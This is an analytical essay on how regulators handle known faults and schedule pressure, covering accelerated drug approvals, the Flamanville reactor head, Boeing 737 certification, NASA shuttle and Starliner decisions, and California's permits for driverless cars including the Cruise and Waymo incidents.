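Patients with a fatal disease can reasonably reply that they don't have time to wait for perfect evidence. Naci and colleagues studied how much these patients gain by not waiting. They estimated that 178,708 people in Medicare, which insures Americans aged 65 and over, used 90 cancer treatments that had accelerated approval. They counted use until each treatment was converted to regular approval or withdrawn, or until the end of 2020. They combined this estimate with survival results from trials and compared those patients with similar patients on standard treatment.

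Early access added an estimated 76,164 years of life by the end of 2022, an average of about five months per patient, but the gains were very uneven. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68 per cent of the gain, while 41 of the 90 approvals produced none and four appeared to shorten lives. About 30,000 patients, or 17 per cent, took a drug for a use that later lost its approval. That share reached 26 per cent in 2020.

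The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The researchers assumed no gain where survival data were missing, which may understate the benefit. When they could not tell from insurance records which of a drug's several uses a patient was taking it for, they assumed one with a proven survival benefit, which may overstate the benefit. They also compared early access with waiting until the FDA actually converted or withdrew each approval. Without early access, some trials might have finished sooner, because patients could have gotten the drug only by joining a trial.

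The gain is large enough to justify keeping the pathway open. It is a much weaker argument for tolerating late trials, because most of the benefit came from a few drugs that worked, while patients spent longest on drugs that didn't. Breast cancer treatments with a survival benefit took an average of 16 months to reach a final decision, compared with 36 months for those without one. In an analysis that capped early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, Medicare's extra cost per year of life gained fell from $263,000 to $179,000.

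### The Flamanville 3 vessel head

Flamanville 3, in Normandy, is an EPR, the same basic design that British regulators assessed in stages. In 2015 its manufacturer, now called Framatome, reported excess carbon in parts of the steel at the top and bottom of the reactor vessel. The excess reduces the steel's mechanical margins (Révolution Énergétique, *Réacteur nucléaire EPR de Flamanville*). After a test programme, the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, concluded in 2017 that the steel was still adequate (World Nuclear News, *ASN gives go-ahead for Flamanville RPV*, 2018).

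ASN (2018) authorised the vessel on condition that the operator, EDF, monitored the ageing of the steel and carried out extra inspections during operation. Nobody had yet shown that those inspections were possible on the head, the removable top of the vessel, so ASN allowed EDF to use the head only until 31 December 2024. It accepted operation without those inspections until then because it knew of no mechanism that would quickly create or enlarge a crack.

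Construction then fell further behind. ASN had expected the reactor to start in October 2019, but by 2023 EDF was aiming for early 2024, so the deadline would have interrupted the first operating cycle. Framatome asked to keep the head until the first scheduled outage, and ASN agreed in its *Décision n° 2023-DC-0760 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 16 mai 2023* (2023). The head would be in use for about 18 months, less than the roughly four years ASN had accepted in 2018. Waiting for the scheduled outage would also spare workers some radiation and avoid the risks of an extra shutdown and restart. Replacing the head before start-up would have delayed the reactor by about a year.

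EDF connected the reactor to the grid at the end of 2024, just as the original deadline would have expired. In April 2026 the regulator, by then renamed ASNR, authorised the head replacement in *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2026-025339* (2026). According to Boursorama's *l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie*, EDF scheduled the outage to begin on 26 September 2026 and last 350 days, with the head replacement among the largest jobs. EDF reportedly asked to postpone some other checks on pressure equipment, but not the new head. *350 jours d’arrêt et déjà un incident* (2026) reports that on 1 October a faulty boron meter set off the reactor's backup safety systems during the shutdown. The incident harmed nobody, but it supports ASN's view that an additional shutdown would have carried some risk.

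The extension was defensible because the deadline moved later while the expected exposure fell. French rules also required the outage to begin within 30 months of fuel loading, which took place on 8 May 2024, so EDF could not delay it beyond early November 2026. The reactor ran for about 21 months after its connection to the grid, somewhat more than ASN had predicted but well under four years.

The original condition was weak because it set a date for retiring the old head but, as far as ASN's account shows, no date for making the new one. ASN (2023) noted that Framatome was still manufacturing the new head in May 2023 and expected to deliver it at the end of summer 2024, a few months after EDF loaded the fuel. With an earlier delivery, EDF could have replaced the old head before the reactor ran, while the head was still clean. Instead, the old head will become radioactive waste. ASN put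 the additional collective radiation dose at 200 person-millisieverts, equivalent to 100 workers receiving 2 millisieverts each.

### The older 737 engine inlet

Boeing's older 737s have a different inlet problem from the MAX's. In 2016 an engine on a Southwest Airlines 737 failed and its inlet came off. Nobody died, and the inlet design stayed the same. In 2018 a fan blade broke on another Southwest 737 and destroyed the engine's cowl. Debris pierced the fuselage and broke a window, and the passenger beside it died.

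After the second accident, the FAA ordered fan blade inspections, which made another break less likely but did not make the inlet more likely to survive one. In October 2021 the FAA published Boeing's request for a seven-year exemption for the 737-600 to 737-900ER, to allow "independent incorporation" of improvements that address a broken fan blade, presumably meaning that airlines could fit each improvement without waiting for the rest. In December 2023 the FAA proposed giving Boeing until mid-2028 to develop stronger inlets and fan casings, The Spokesman-Review reported.

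That date is ten years after the fatal accident and twelve after the earlier one. It is close to the end of the seven years Boeing had requested, so the FAA may have based its deadline on Boeing's estimate. At 3,000 hours a year, an aircraft flies 30,000 hours in ten years. The European formula would allow ten years only for a defect causing no more than 5 catastrophes per billion flight hours, and the fleet cap would require a still lower rate for a large fleet. Neither accident destroyed the aircraft, and the inspections should prevent some blade failures, so the true rate may be that low, but Boeing would have to show this with figures.

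Extending the deadline had different effects in the two cases. While Flamanville's construction ran late, the defective head sat in a reactor that was not operating. The 737s carried passengers every day, so each extra year increased passengers' exposure to the hazard. When a company asks for more time, the authority should first calculate how much extra use the extension would allow, and then ask what the company has done with the time already given.

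### A condition written badly and well

The hypothetical electric ferry from the first section has a battery monitor that sometimes gives false readings below freezing. A weak condition might read:

> The operator should address the battery monitor issue as soon as practicable, avoid operating in very cold weather and keep the authority informed.

The operator could comply by holding a meeting about the monitor. A better version would be:

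> This condition binds Harbour Link Ltd and any later holder of the approval. Until the authority confirms the repair in writing, the ferry may carry passengers only when the air temperature is above 3°C. By 30 June 2027, Harbour Link must fit a new monitor of a type that has given no false readings in 3,000 independent laboratory tests between −20°C and 5°C. It must order the monitor by 31 January and submit the test results by 30 April. The authority must assess the results within 30 days. Harbour Link must report passenger hours, false readings and progress each month, and any false reading with passengers aboard within 24 hours. If the authority has not confirmed the repair by 30 June, permission to carry passengers ends that day, even if Harbour Link has requested more time, but the ferry may still carry cargo. The authority may extend the 30 June deadline once, by up to 60 days, if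 it publishes its reasons and the additional passenger hours it expects.

Under the zero-failure rule, 3,000 tests without a false reading would show with 95 per cent confidence that the new monitor gives one less than once in 1,000 times under those conditions. The sixth paragraph protects the company from losing its passengers through the authority's delays. Choosing June also leaves room for error, because the fault appears only in frost and, even with the full extension, the repair would be due by the end of August, before frost could return.

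## How schedule pressure changes certification decisions

Schedule pressure affects certification decisions through four groups. An applicant's managers may play down a fault because taking it seriously would delay deliveries. Company employees who certify on the authority's behalf may sign because those managers want them to. Officials at the authority may approve a product because a review deadline is close, and legislators may change the rule or the deadline. The effects are easiest to measure at drug regulators, which have approved thousands of products on known dates and kept records of what later went wrong.

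### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Before 1992 the FDA had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs. That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA promises to decide 90 per cent of applications by a set deadline. By 2008 the deadline was ten months for most drugs and six for priority drugs. Fees by then paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviews, and it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff if it missed its targets.

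*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs approved earlier or after the deadline. It counted how many in each group later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label.

The first published figures were 14 per cent for near-deadline drugs and 3 per cent for the others, but FDA staff could not reproduce them. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said many were also missing from the FDA's records. The corrected figures, for approvals from 1993 to 2005, are 15 per cent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 per cent of 226 others.

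Those percentages correspond to about 13 and 11 drugs. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, but it depends on how researchers classify a few drugs. If three of the 13 were misclassified, the result would be barely distinguishable from chance.

The FDA also objected to the comparison. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. But in the corrected data, only 28 per cent of drugs were in the near-deadline group. The two sides may have been counting different deadlines, because a drug that the FDA approves only after a second review has missed its first deadline but may meet a later one. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, told CTV News that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse.

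#### Later studies

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The researchers adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal figure is much less certain than it looks.

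FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also disputed these results in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that the 2012 study contained data errors and left out obvious factors that could explain the link. When they corrected the data and added those factors, the link was no longer statistically significant.

Two further studies in 2017 produced different results on whether drugs approved near the FDA's deadline had more safety problems later. FDA staff examined more than 200 drugs, of which 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received boxed warnings. How close the approval was to the deadline did not predict either outcome, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. A team including Nicholas Downing, a doctor at a Boston hospital, studied 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and also counted FDA safety communications about drugs already on sale.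 The team found significantly more safety events among drugs approved near the deadline (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*).

Drugs approved near their deadlines probably did have more safety problems. The most useful independent support comes from Downing's team, which had less at stake in the dispute than FDA staff, who had a reason to defend their agency, or Carpenter, who had a reason to defend his first result. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how many more problems these drugs had, because samples of a few hundred drugs with a few dozen serious problems produce unstable estimates.

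#### What the evidence shows about cause

There is much better evidence that deadlines change *when* the FDA approves drugs. Carpenter and colleagues analysed the timing of 1,034 approvals from 1950 to 2008. Under the six-month deadline, the approval rate for pending priority drugs was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as high as in the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines began. For ordinary drugs, the approval rate peaked in the twelfth month under the twelve-month deadline and in the tenth month after 1997, when the deadline became ten months. The tenth-month peak was less distinct, but the shift is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadline.

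The safety difference may also arise because reviewers approve easy drugs early and use all the available time on difficult ones, so drugs approved near the deadline could be riskier for reasons unrelated to haste. The studies adjust for novelty and priority status, but they can't measure how worried the reviewers were. However, drugs approved after the deadline count against this explanation, because they were presumably at least as difficult, yet they belong to the comparison group, which had fewer problems. The extra months may have helped by giving the company time to supply more data or the FDA time to write a better label.

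Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage from deadlines occurs late in the review. Data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the final discussions, when officials settle the warnings and the plan for managing risks. If so, a rushed authority may be right to approve a product but set the wrong conditions for its use. This is especially dangerous when the product has a known fault, because its safety may depend on operating limits that officials write in the last few weeks.

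A deadline can make some approvals worse without making drugs more dangerous overall. In *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. The law also paid for more reviewers, which may have offset the effect of haste.

### Surges without a formal deadline

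Officials also hurry to meet dates that no rule imposes. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined more than 8,000 drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. December accounted for 15 per cent of American approvals and 21 per cent of those elsewhere, when an even spread would give about 8 per cent. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in Asia. Neither holiday had this effect in places where it isn't widely celebrated.

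Formal targets cannot produce this pattern, because they run from the date of each application and differ between countries. The FDA's reporting year also ends in September, not December. Cohen and colleagues conclude that officials like to finish pending work before a new period begins. They favour approval over refusal because an approval is a visible achievement, whereas a refusal brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients. Any harm from a bad approval may take years to appear.

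Drugs approved in December later had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects. The researchers tested the main innocent explanations:

- **Harder drugs.** December drugs were no more novel than others, and adjusting for disease, market size and priority status did not remove the difference.
- **Companies timing their applications.** Drugs whose application dates made them due in December did not have more adverse effects. The problem was confined to those that the FDA actually approved then.
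- **Workload.** In years when officials left more approvals until December, each December drug had more adverse effects. This is what one would expect if haste were the cause.

This is stronger evidence of haste than the 2008 study offered, because how hard a drug is to review has no obvious connection with Thanksgiving. The size of the effect is uncertain. With the fullest controls, the American estimate is compatible with anything from almost no difference to about 50 per cent more reports. The European range is narrower, at roughly 6 to 32 per cent more. Doctors and patients also fail to report many adverse effects, and a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm.

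Cohen and colleagues used the 20 per cent figure to estimate deaths. An average of 77 drugs gained approval in the US and EU each December, and comparable drugs had about 1,200 adverse reports each. An increase of 20 per cent would add roughly 18,500 reports, and since 7.6 per cent of American reports involve a death, this gives about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions gave up to 9,000. Both figures are rough guesses, because they count every extra reported death as a consequence of rushed review.

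### Company staff who certify for the FAA

Under an Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to make certification findings on its behalf. This gives the agency access to far more engineers and inspectors than it employs, but the manufacturer still pays these employees and decides their promotions. A manager with aircraft to deliver can therefore put pressure on the person who decides whether those aircraft comply.

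The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These results suggest that the employees' independence was not secure, though a survey of perceptions can't establish that anyone approved an unsafe design.

In 2020 the FAA proposed fines of $1.25 million over interference with authorised employees at Boeing's South Carolina plant. In September 2025 it proposed a further $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of these, an authorised employee decided that a 737 MAX did not comply with the applicable standards. According to the FAA, another Boeing employee pressed that person to sign it off anyway so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

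The 2025 case concerned whether an individual aircraft was fit for delivery, not whether the design was safe. The same conflict of interest exists in design work, where it is more serious because a wrong finding affects every aircraft of the type. Such pressure is also hard to detect, because the signature of an employee who gives in looks like any other. The FAA learns of the pressure if the employee resists and reports it.

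The FAA still relies on delegation. Shepardson and Catchpole report in *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker* that in July 2026 the agency decided to let Boeing issue the airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA based the decision on an extensive review that found consistent production quality. That finding is a reason to trust the aircraft, but it doesn't show that an inspector could safely refuse to sign for one.

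### The 2022 deadline for the 737 MAX

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. From 27 December 2022, the Act barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless its crew-alerting system met a modern standard, which the 737's did not. A system that meets the standard helps pilots work out which of several simultaneous warnings matters most. In both crashes, a false reading of the aircraft's angle to the airflow (the angle of attack) set off a confusing set of alerts.

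Boeing expected to certify the MAX 7 and MAX 10 before the deadline, which would have let both keep the older cockpit alerting system. By mid-2022 it was running out of time, and in July chief executive Dave Calhoun said Boeing might cancel the MAX 10 if Congress did not act. The company also argued that having similar cockpit alerts on every MAX was safer because pilots move between models.

The argument for keeping the old cockpit had some merit, since a pilot used to one set of warnings may misread another. But the same argument could justify keeping it indefinitely. The threat to cancel was about jobs and orders, and was not evidence that the older system was safe enough.

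Congress waived the requirement in a spending law in December 2022. In exchange, it required the whole MAX family to have a system to deal with false angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. AVweb reports that the FAA's certification of the MAX 10 in October 2026 set the deadlines for both improvements. New 737s must have them from October 2027, and airlines must fit them to existing MAX aircraft by October 2029.

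The waiver helped safety in one way, by giving the FAA more time. Under the original deadline, Boeing had much to gain from approval in December instead of January, which put pressure on the agency to finish quickly. The FAA certified the MAX 7 more than three and a half years after Congress removed the deadline, once Boeing had redesigned the engine anti-ice system. In autumn 2026, it was also able to pause the nearly finished MAX 10 review to examine the navigation software.

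The retrofit requirement for the MAX 8 and MAX 9 is weak because Congress counted the deadline from the certification of the MAX 10. If the FAA had certified the MAX 10 at the end of 2023, airlines would have had to finish the retrofit by the end of 2026. Each month of delay in Boeing's programme let airlines fly passengers on the older models for another month without the improvements. Congress could have prevented this by requiring the retrofit within three years of certification or by a fixed date, whichever came first.

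The commercial stakes help explain the pressure on legislators. According to AVweb, Boeing had 1,555 orders for the MAX 10 from more than 30 customers. These made up over 30 per cent of its outstanding MAX orders. Boeing's shares rose 6.7 per cent on the day the FAA certified the much less popular MAX 7.

### Repeated acceptance of a known fault in spaceflight

The drug studies measure the effect of one date on one decision, while NASA's accidents show how pressure can affect many decisions about the same fault. NASA is an imperfect comparison because it buys and operates spacecraft and also decides whether they may fly, with no separate certification authority. But it has left unusually detailed records of how engineers and managers argued about known faults.

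#### Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters to keep hot gas from escaping. The design permitted no damage to these seals, but in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas eroded one of them. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, analysed the damage and concluded that the joint had enough margin to keep flying. They also accepted further erosion on later flights.

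In 1985 a primary seal in a nozzle joint failed completely and the backup seal was damaged. NASA then imposed a launch constraint, which bars launches until the problem is resolved. The manager responsible waived it for each flight that followed. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed during the launch of Challenger, and all seven crew members died.

The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching because the cold would stiffen the rubber seals. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers reversed it. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that NASA had in effect asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe. They could not, because they had little data on cold seals. Under the normal rule, which required proof that a launch was safe, that lack of data would have been a reason not to launch.

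The engineers' charts that night concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which made the available data seem less worrying than they were. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included the undamaged flights, and found that all four launches with joints at about 17°C or colder had damage, compared with three of about twenty warmer launches.

The shuttle's overall record was also weak evidence. Twenty-four flights without a disaster show only that the risk was probably below about 1 in 8 per flight, by the zero-failure bound. The relevant record for cold launches was four flights. Even if every cold launch had a 50 per cent chance of disaster, four in a row would succeed about 6 per cent of the time.

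Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, also criticised officials' claim that one seal had a safety factor of three because gas had burned only a third of the way through it. A safety factor is spare strength in a part that is working as designed. These seals were not supposed to burn at all, so the erosion was evidence that engineers did not understand the joint.

#### Normalization of deviance

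The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the process the normalization of deviance. It works as follows:

1. Engineers observe something that the design does not allow.
2. They investigate and find a reason why it is tolerable within certain limits.
3. Managers formally accept the risk, and the next flight succeeds.
4. The accepted damage becomes the new standard, so engineers compare later damage with it and no longer with the original design.

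In Vaughan's account, people mostly followed the safety rules, held the required reviews and believed the conclusions they reached. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. She argued that schedule pressure had become part of the ordinary working culture and affected what people accepted as a good enough reason to stop. A search for dishonest individuals would therefore miss much of the problem.

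NASA had come to treat the shuttle like an airline fleet already in service, requiring proof that a launch was dangerous instead of proof that it was safe. But each launch was a separate decision, and nobody was in danger while the shuttle stayed on the ground.

#### Columbia

The pattern recurred with the insulating foam on the shuttle's external fuel tank. The design requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam had done so since the first flight. NASA came to treat the damage mainly as something to repair between flights. In October 2002, foam from one part of the tank hit a booster, and managers decided the shuttle could keep flying. Two flights later, in January 2003, foam from the same area hit Columbia's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

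While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to get images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The accident investigation board concluded that the engineers had again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. They needed the images to do so. The board also found that pressure to meet a February 2004 date for the assembly of the International Space Station had influenced managers.

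#### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule flew its first crew to the space station in June 2024. NASA and Boeing knew before launch that the propulsion system was leaking helium, but they judged that the capsule could tolerate a much larger leak. Some thrusters had also failed on an uncrewed test flight in 2022. During the crewed flight, more leaks appeared and five thrusters stopped working as the capsule approached the station. The crew recovered most of the thrusters and docked safely.

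Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the two astronauts home. NASA was not satisfied that anyone could predict how the thrusters would behave, and in August it decided to return Starliner empty. The capsule landed safely in September. The safe landing does not show that NASA was wrong, just as successful shuttle flights did not show that the seals were safe. NASA had again made the people who wanted to fly prove that flying was safe, and it could do this because another company's spacecraft could collect the crew.

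NASA published its investigation in February 2026 and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, poor leadership and cultural problems. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency's wish for two companies that could carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. NASA wanted the second company partly for safety, because a second spacecraft gives the station's crew another way home. A safety goal for the whole programme can therefore create pressure to accept more risk on one flight.

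#### Artemis II

The heat shield of NASA's Orion capsule is a harder test of Vaughan's idea. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, the capsule dipped into the atmosphere, rose and then descended again, and charred material broke away from the shield in more than 100 places. NASA concluded in 2024 that heat had built up inside the shield between the two dips and produced gas that could not escape, so pressure cracked the outer layer. The next capsule already had its shield attached. NASA kept that shield and planned a re-entry with less time between the dips.

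NASA flew four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026, and they returned safely. As in the shuttle cases, NASA chose to fly with a part that had not behaved as designed and relied on analysis to explain why that was tolerable. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, objected that the agency did not understand the part's cracking well enough to predict it.

Artemis II looks more like an approval with an operating limitation than a case of normalized deviance, provided that NASA's explanation of the cracking is correct. NASA spent about two years looking for the cause, reproduced the cracking in ground tests and had an independent team review its conclusions. It then changed the conditions it believed had caused the damage. The shuttle's managers, by contrast, kept flying in conditions they knew could damage the seals, including colder weather than before.

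The crew's safe return does little to confirm that explanation, since the Artemis I capsule also landed intact. The better test is to compare the recovered shield with the damage NASA predicted for the new re-entry. If the shield lost much more material than predicted, NASA would have to re-examine the explanation before using a similar shield.

### The cost of delay

Deadlines exist because slow decisions also do harm. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the main complaint against the FDA was that it took too long to approve drugs it would eventually accept. The years of life that patients gained from accelerated approval of cancer drugs show how much harm such delays can do. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that if regulators are generally too cautious, hurried approvals could benefit the public despite causing more adverse effects.

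Even if the normal drug review is too strict, that would not justify a lower standard that applies only in December. The authority should relax the review for every drug and explain why. Otherwise, patients face different risks depending on when an official happened to finish the file.

Waiting does less harm when people have an alternative, as most airlines do, and the cost is then mainly financial, though it can still be large. When the FAA certified the MAX 7, about 30 finished MAX 7s and nine MAX 10s were awaiting delivery, according to Shepardson and Catchpole. An applicant who says that delay is dangerous should have to identify who is at risk while waiting, and from what. A purely financial loss can justify hiring more reviewers but not accepting weaker evidence.

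### Countermeasures

The 2008 drug study recommended relying more on staff and less on deadlines, on the grounds that this would keep reviews just as fast without the added risk, according to Psychiatric Times. The evidence for this is indirect because the 1992 law introduced deadlines and additional staff together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The FDA began to relax its adherence to the deadlines in spring 2008, which offers a natural test. If deadlines were causing safety problems, the gap between near-deadline drugs and others should have narrowed for drugs approved after that.

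Cohen and colleagues propose two apparently untested remedies for surges in approvals. The first would limit the approvals in any month to twice the average of the previous eleven. By their figures, this would do nothing in a typical American year, because December approvals are about 1.95 times the average of the other months. It would have more effect in the other countries they studied, where the ratio is about 2.9. A limit could also move the rush to November.

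Their second proposal is a "holding tank", in which officials would re-examine in early January the drugs approved just before the end of the year. This targets the rushed decisions and delays each drug by only a few weeks. It would work best if different people carried out the second review, since the original reviewers have a reason to confirm their decision. For a product with a known fault, the new reviewers could concentrate on the conditions of approval, where Carpenter and colleagues suspect that haste does the most damage.

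The 2020 aviation safety act made it unlawful for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with employees acting for the FAA. The incident behind the fine proposed in 2025 occurred at least two and a half years after the act became law, so the ban did not eliminate the pressure. But the employee had found the aircraft non-compliant, and the FAA later learned of the pressure and proposed the fine. Giving the FAA a say in these employees' pay and promotion, or rotating them away from programmes with imminent deliveries, could protect them further. Neither would help much if employees still expected to suffer for reporting a manager.

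Independent technical staff can also resist schedule pressure if they have the authority to stop the programme. After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended an engineering authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA strengthened its independent engineering and safety organisations, and in August 2024 their concerns helped persuade it to return Starliner without its crew. They had not prevented the spacecraft's launch with a known leak two months earlier, which suggests that independent advice is more effective once a fault is obvious.

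The simplest safeguard is to decide in advance what evidence would stop the next flight or delivery. When an authority accepts a known fault, it can record how often it expects the fault to occur, how much damage it expects, and what result would automatically reopen the decision. If NASA had set a firm limit after the first eroded seal, later and worse damage would have exceeded it. NASA's waivers of the 1985 launch constraint show that managers should not be able to waive, on their own, a limit that threatens their schedule. Someone outside the programme should have to approve any waiver in writing before the next launch date is set.

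## Staged approval of automated vehicles and medical AI

Some AI products already need permission from a regulator that can refuse, narrow or revoke it. California's permits for automated vehicles let a company remove the human driver only in steps. American medical regulators can approve a product together with a list of changes the company may make later. In both systems, regulators rely heavily on companies to report what goes wrong.

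### California's three steps

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which includes selling the vehicles or carrying paying passengers. It tightened the rules in April 2026, as announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For a driverless taxi the steps are now:

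| Step | Who can intervene | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver in the car | A safety case and a driver training programme |
| Testing without a driver | Remote staff | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, and a safety case |
| Deployment | Remote staff | 50,000 miles of testing without a driver, a safety case, and a year of reports on collisions, hard braking and stranded vehicles |

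Heavy trucks must drive 500,000 miles at each testing step. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, the safety case must cover the vehicle's hardware and software, its AI, its cybersecurity and the company's operations, and the DMV may consult outside experts when reviewing it.

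California DMV's deployment rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also address known weaknesses. An applicant must identify common conditions, such as fog or roadworks, in which its vehicles cannot drive reliably, and explain how they will react. It must also certify that they cannot drive themselves outside their approved area and conditions. A company can therefore leave a known failure mode unresolved if it keeps its vehicles out of the conditions that trigger the failure. To remove such a restriction later, the company must apply again with an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles.

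Driving the required mileage helps find frequent faults but gives little information about rare ones. By the zero-failure bound, 50,000 miles without a given event shows only that the event probably happens less than once in about 17,000 miles. Traffic in the United States kills roughly one person per 80 million miles. The DMV must therefore judge the risk of death mainly from the safety case, which the applicant writes.

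A California deployment permit has no expiry date. The company needs new approval from the DMV for seven kinds of change, including new areas, new types of road, longer hours and a speed increase of more than 15 miles per hour. It can replace its driving software without approval unless the new software brings about one of those changes, even though the permit is largely a judgement about how the software drives.

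The DMV can suspend a permit after 30 days' notice for a broad range of breaches, including misleading data. It can suspend immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information, if the vehicles pose an imminent hazard, or if their driving system is under an open federal recall. It can also impose narrower restrictions, such as limiting the number of vehicles, the area or the hours, or requiring a test driver in the car again, which returns the company to an earlier step.

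Since July 2026, police officers have been able to send a company a notice when they see one of its vehicles break a traffic law. The company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notices give the DMV information that originates outside the company.

### Cruise and the missing seconds

The DMV had reason to want such a source. In August 2023 another state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered the vehicle towards the kerb, dragging her about 6 metres underneath.

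Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed a video that ended when the vehicle first stopped, and officials learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its main reasons were that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver.

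Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that staff had tried to play it in several meetings with regulators, but that internet problems had probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. Staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, relying on the video to show it. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

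The law firm's account is more favorable to Cruise than the DMV's, but the regulator faced the same difficulty in both. Cruise did not volunteer the worst part of the crash, and it kept its permits for three weeks afterward. Cruise could correct the serious software error, and recalled 950 vehicles to do so, but the DMV had no comparably quick way to decide which of Cruise's other reports to believe. When a regulator relies on company data, one misleading report can undermine the evidence for the whole permit.

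The 2026 rules only partly solve this. They require more data and let the DMV suspend a company for incorrect or misleading information in any submission. But they require the on-board recorder to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, while the dispute about Cruise was over what happened afterwards. A stronger rule would also cover the minutes after a collision and require the company to hand over the full recording within a day.

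### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's self-driving cars passed stopped school buses, and the company's first repair did not fix this known fault. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation the following month.

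Waymo found a software problem that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then continue past it. It updated the software on 17 November and said the cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

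The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were carrying students. Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations", a district spokesperson said in Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). On 10 December the company notified NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A software recall in the United States does not have to take cars off the road, and Waymo, which had already updated all its cars, kept operating, according to Good Morning America's *Waymo issue voluntary software recall after close calls*.

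The violations continued, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, described one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. There was no collision.

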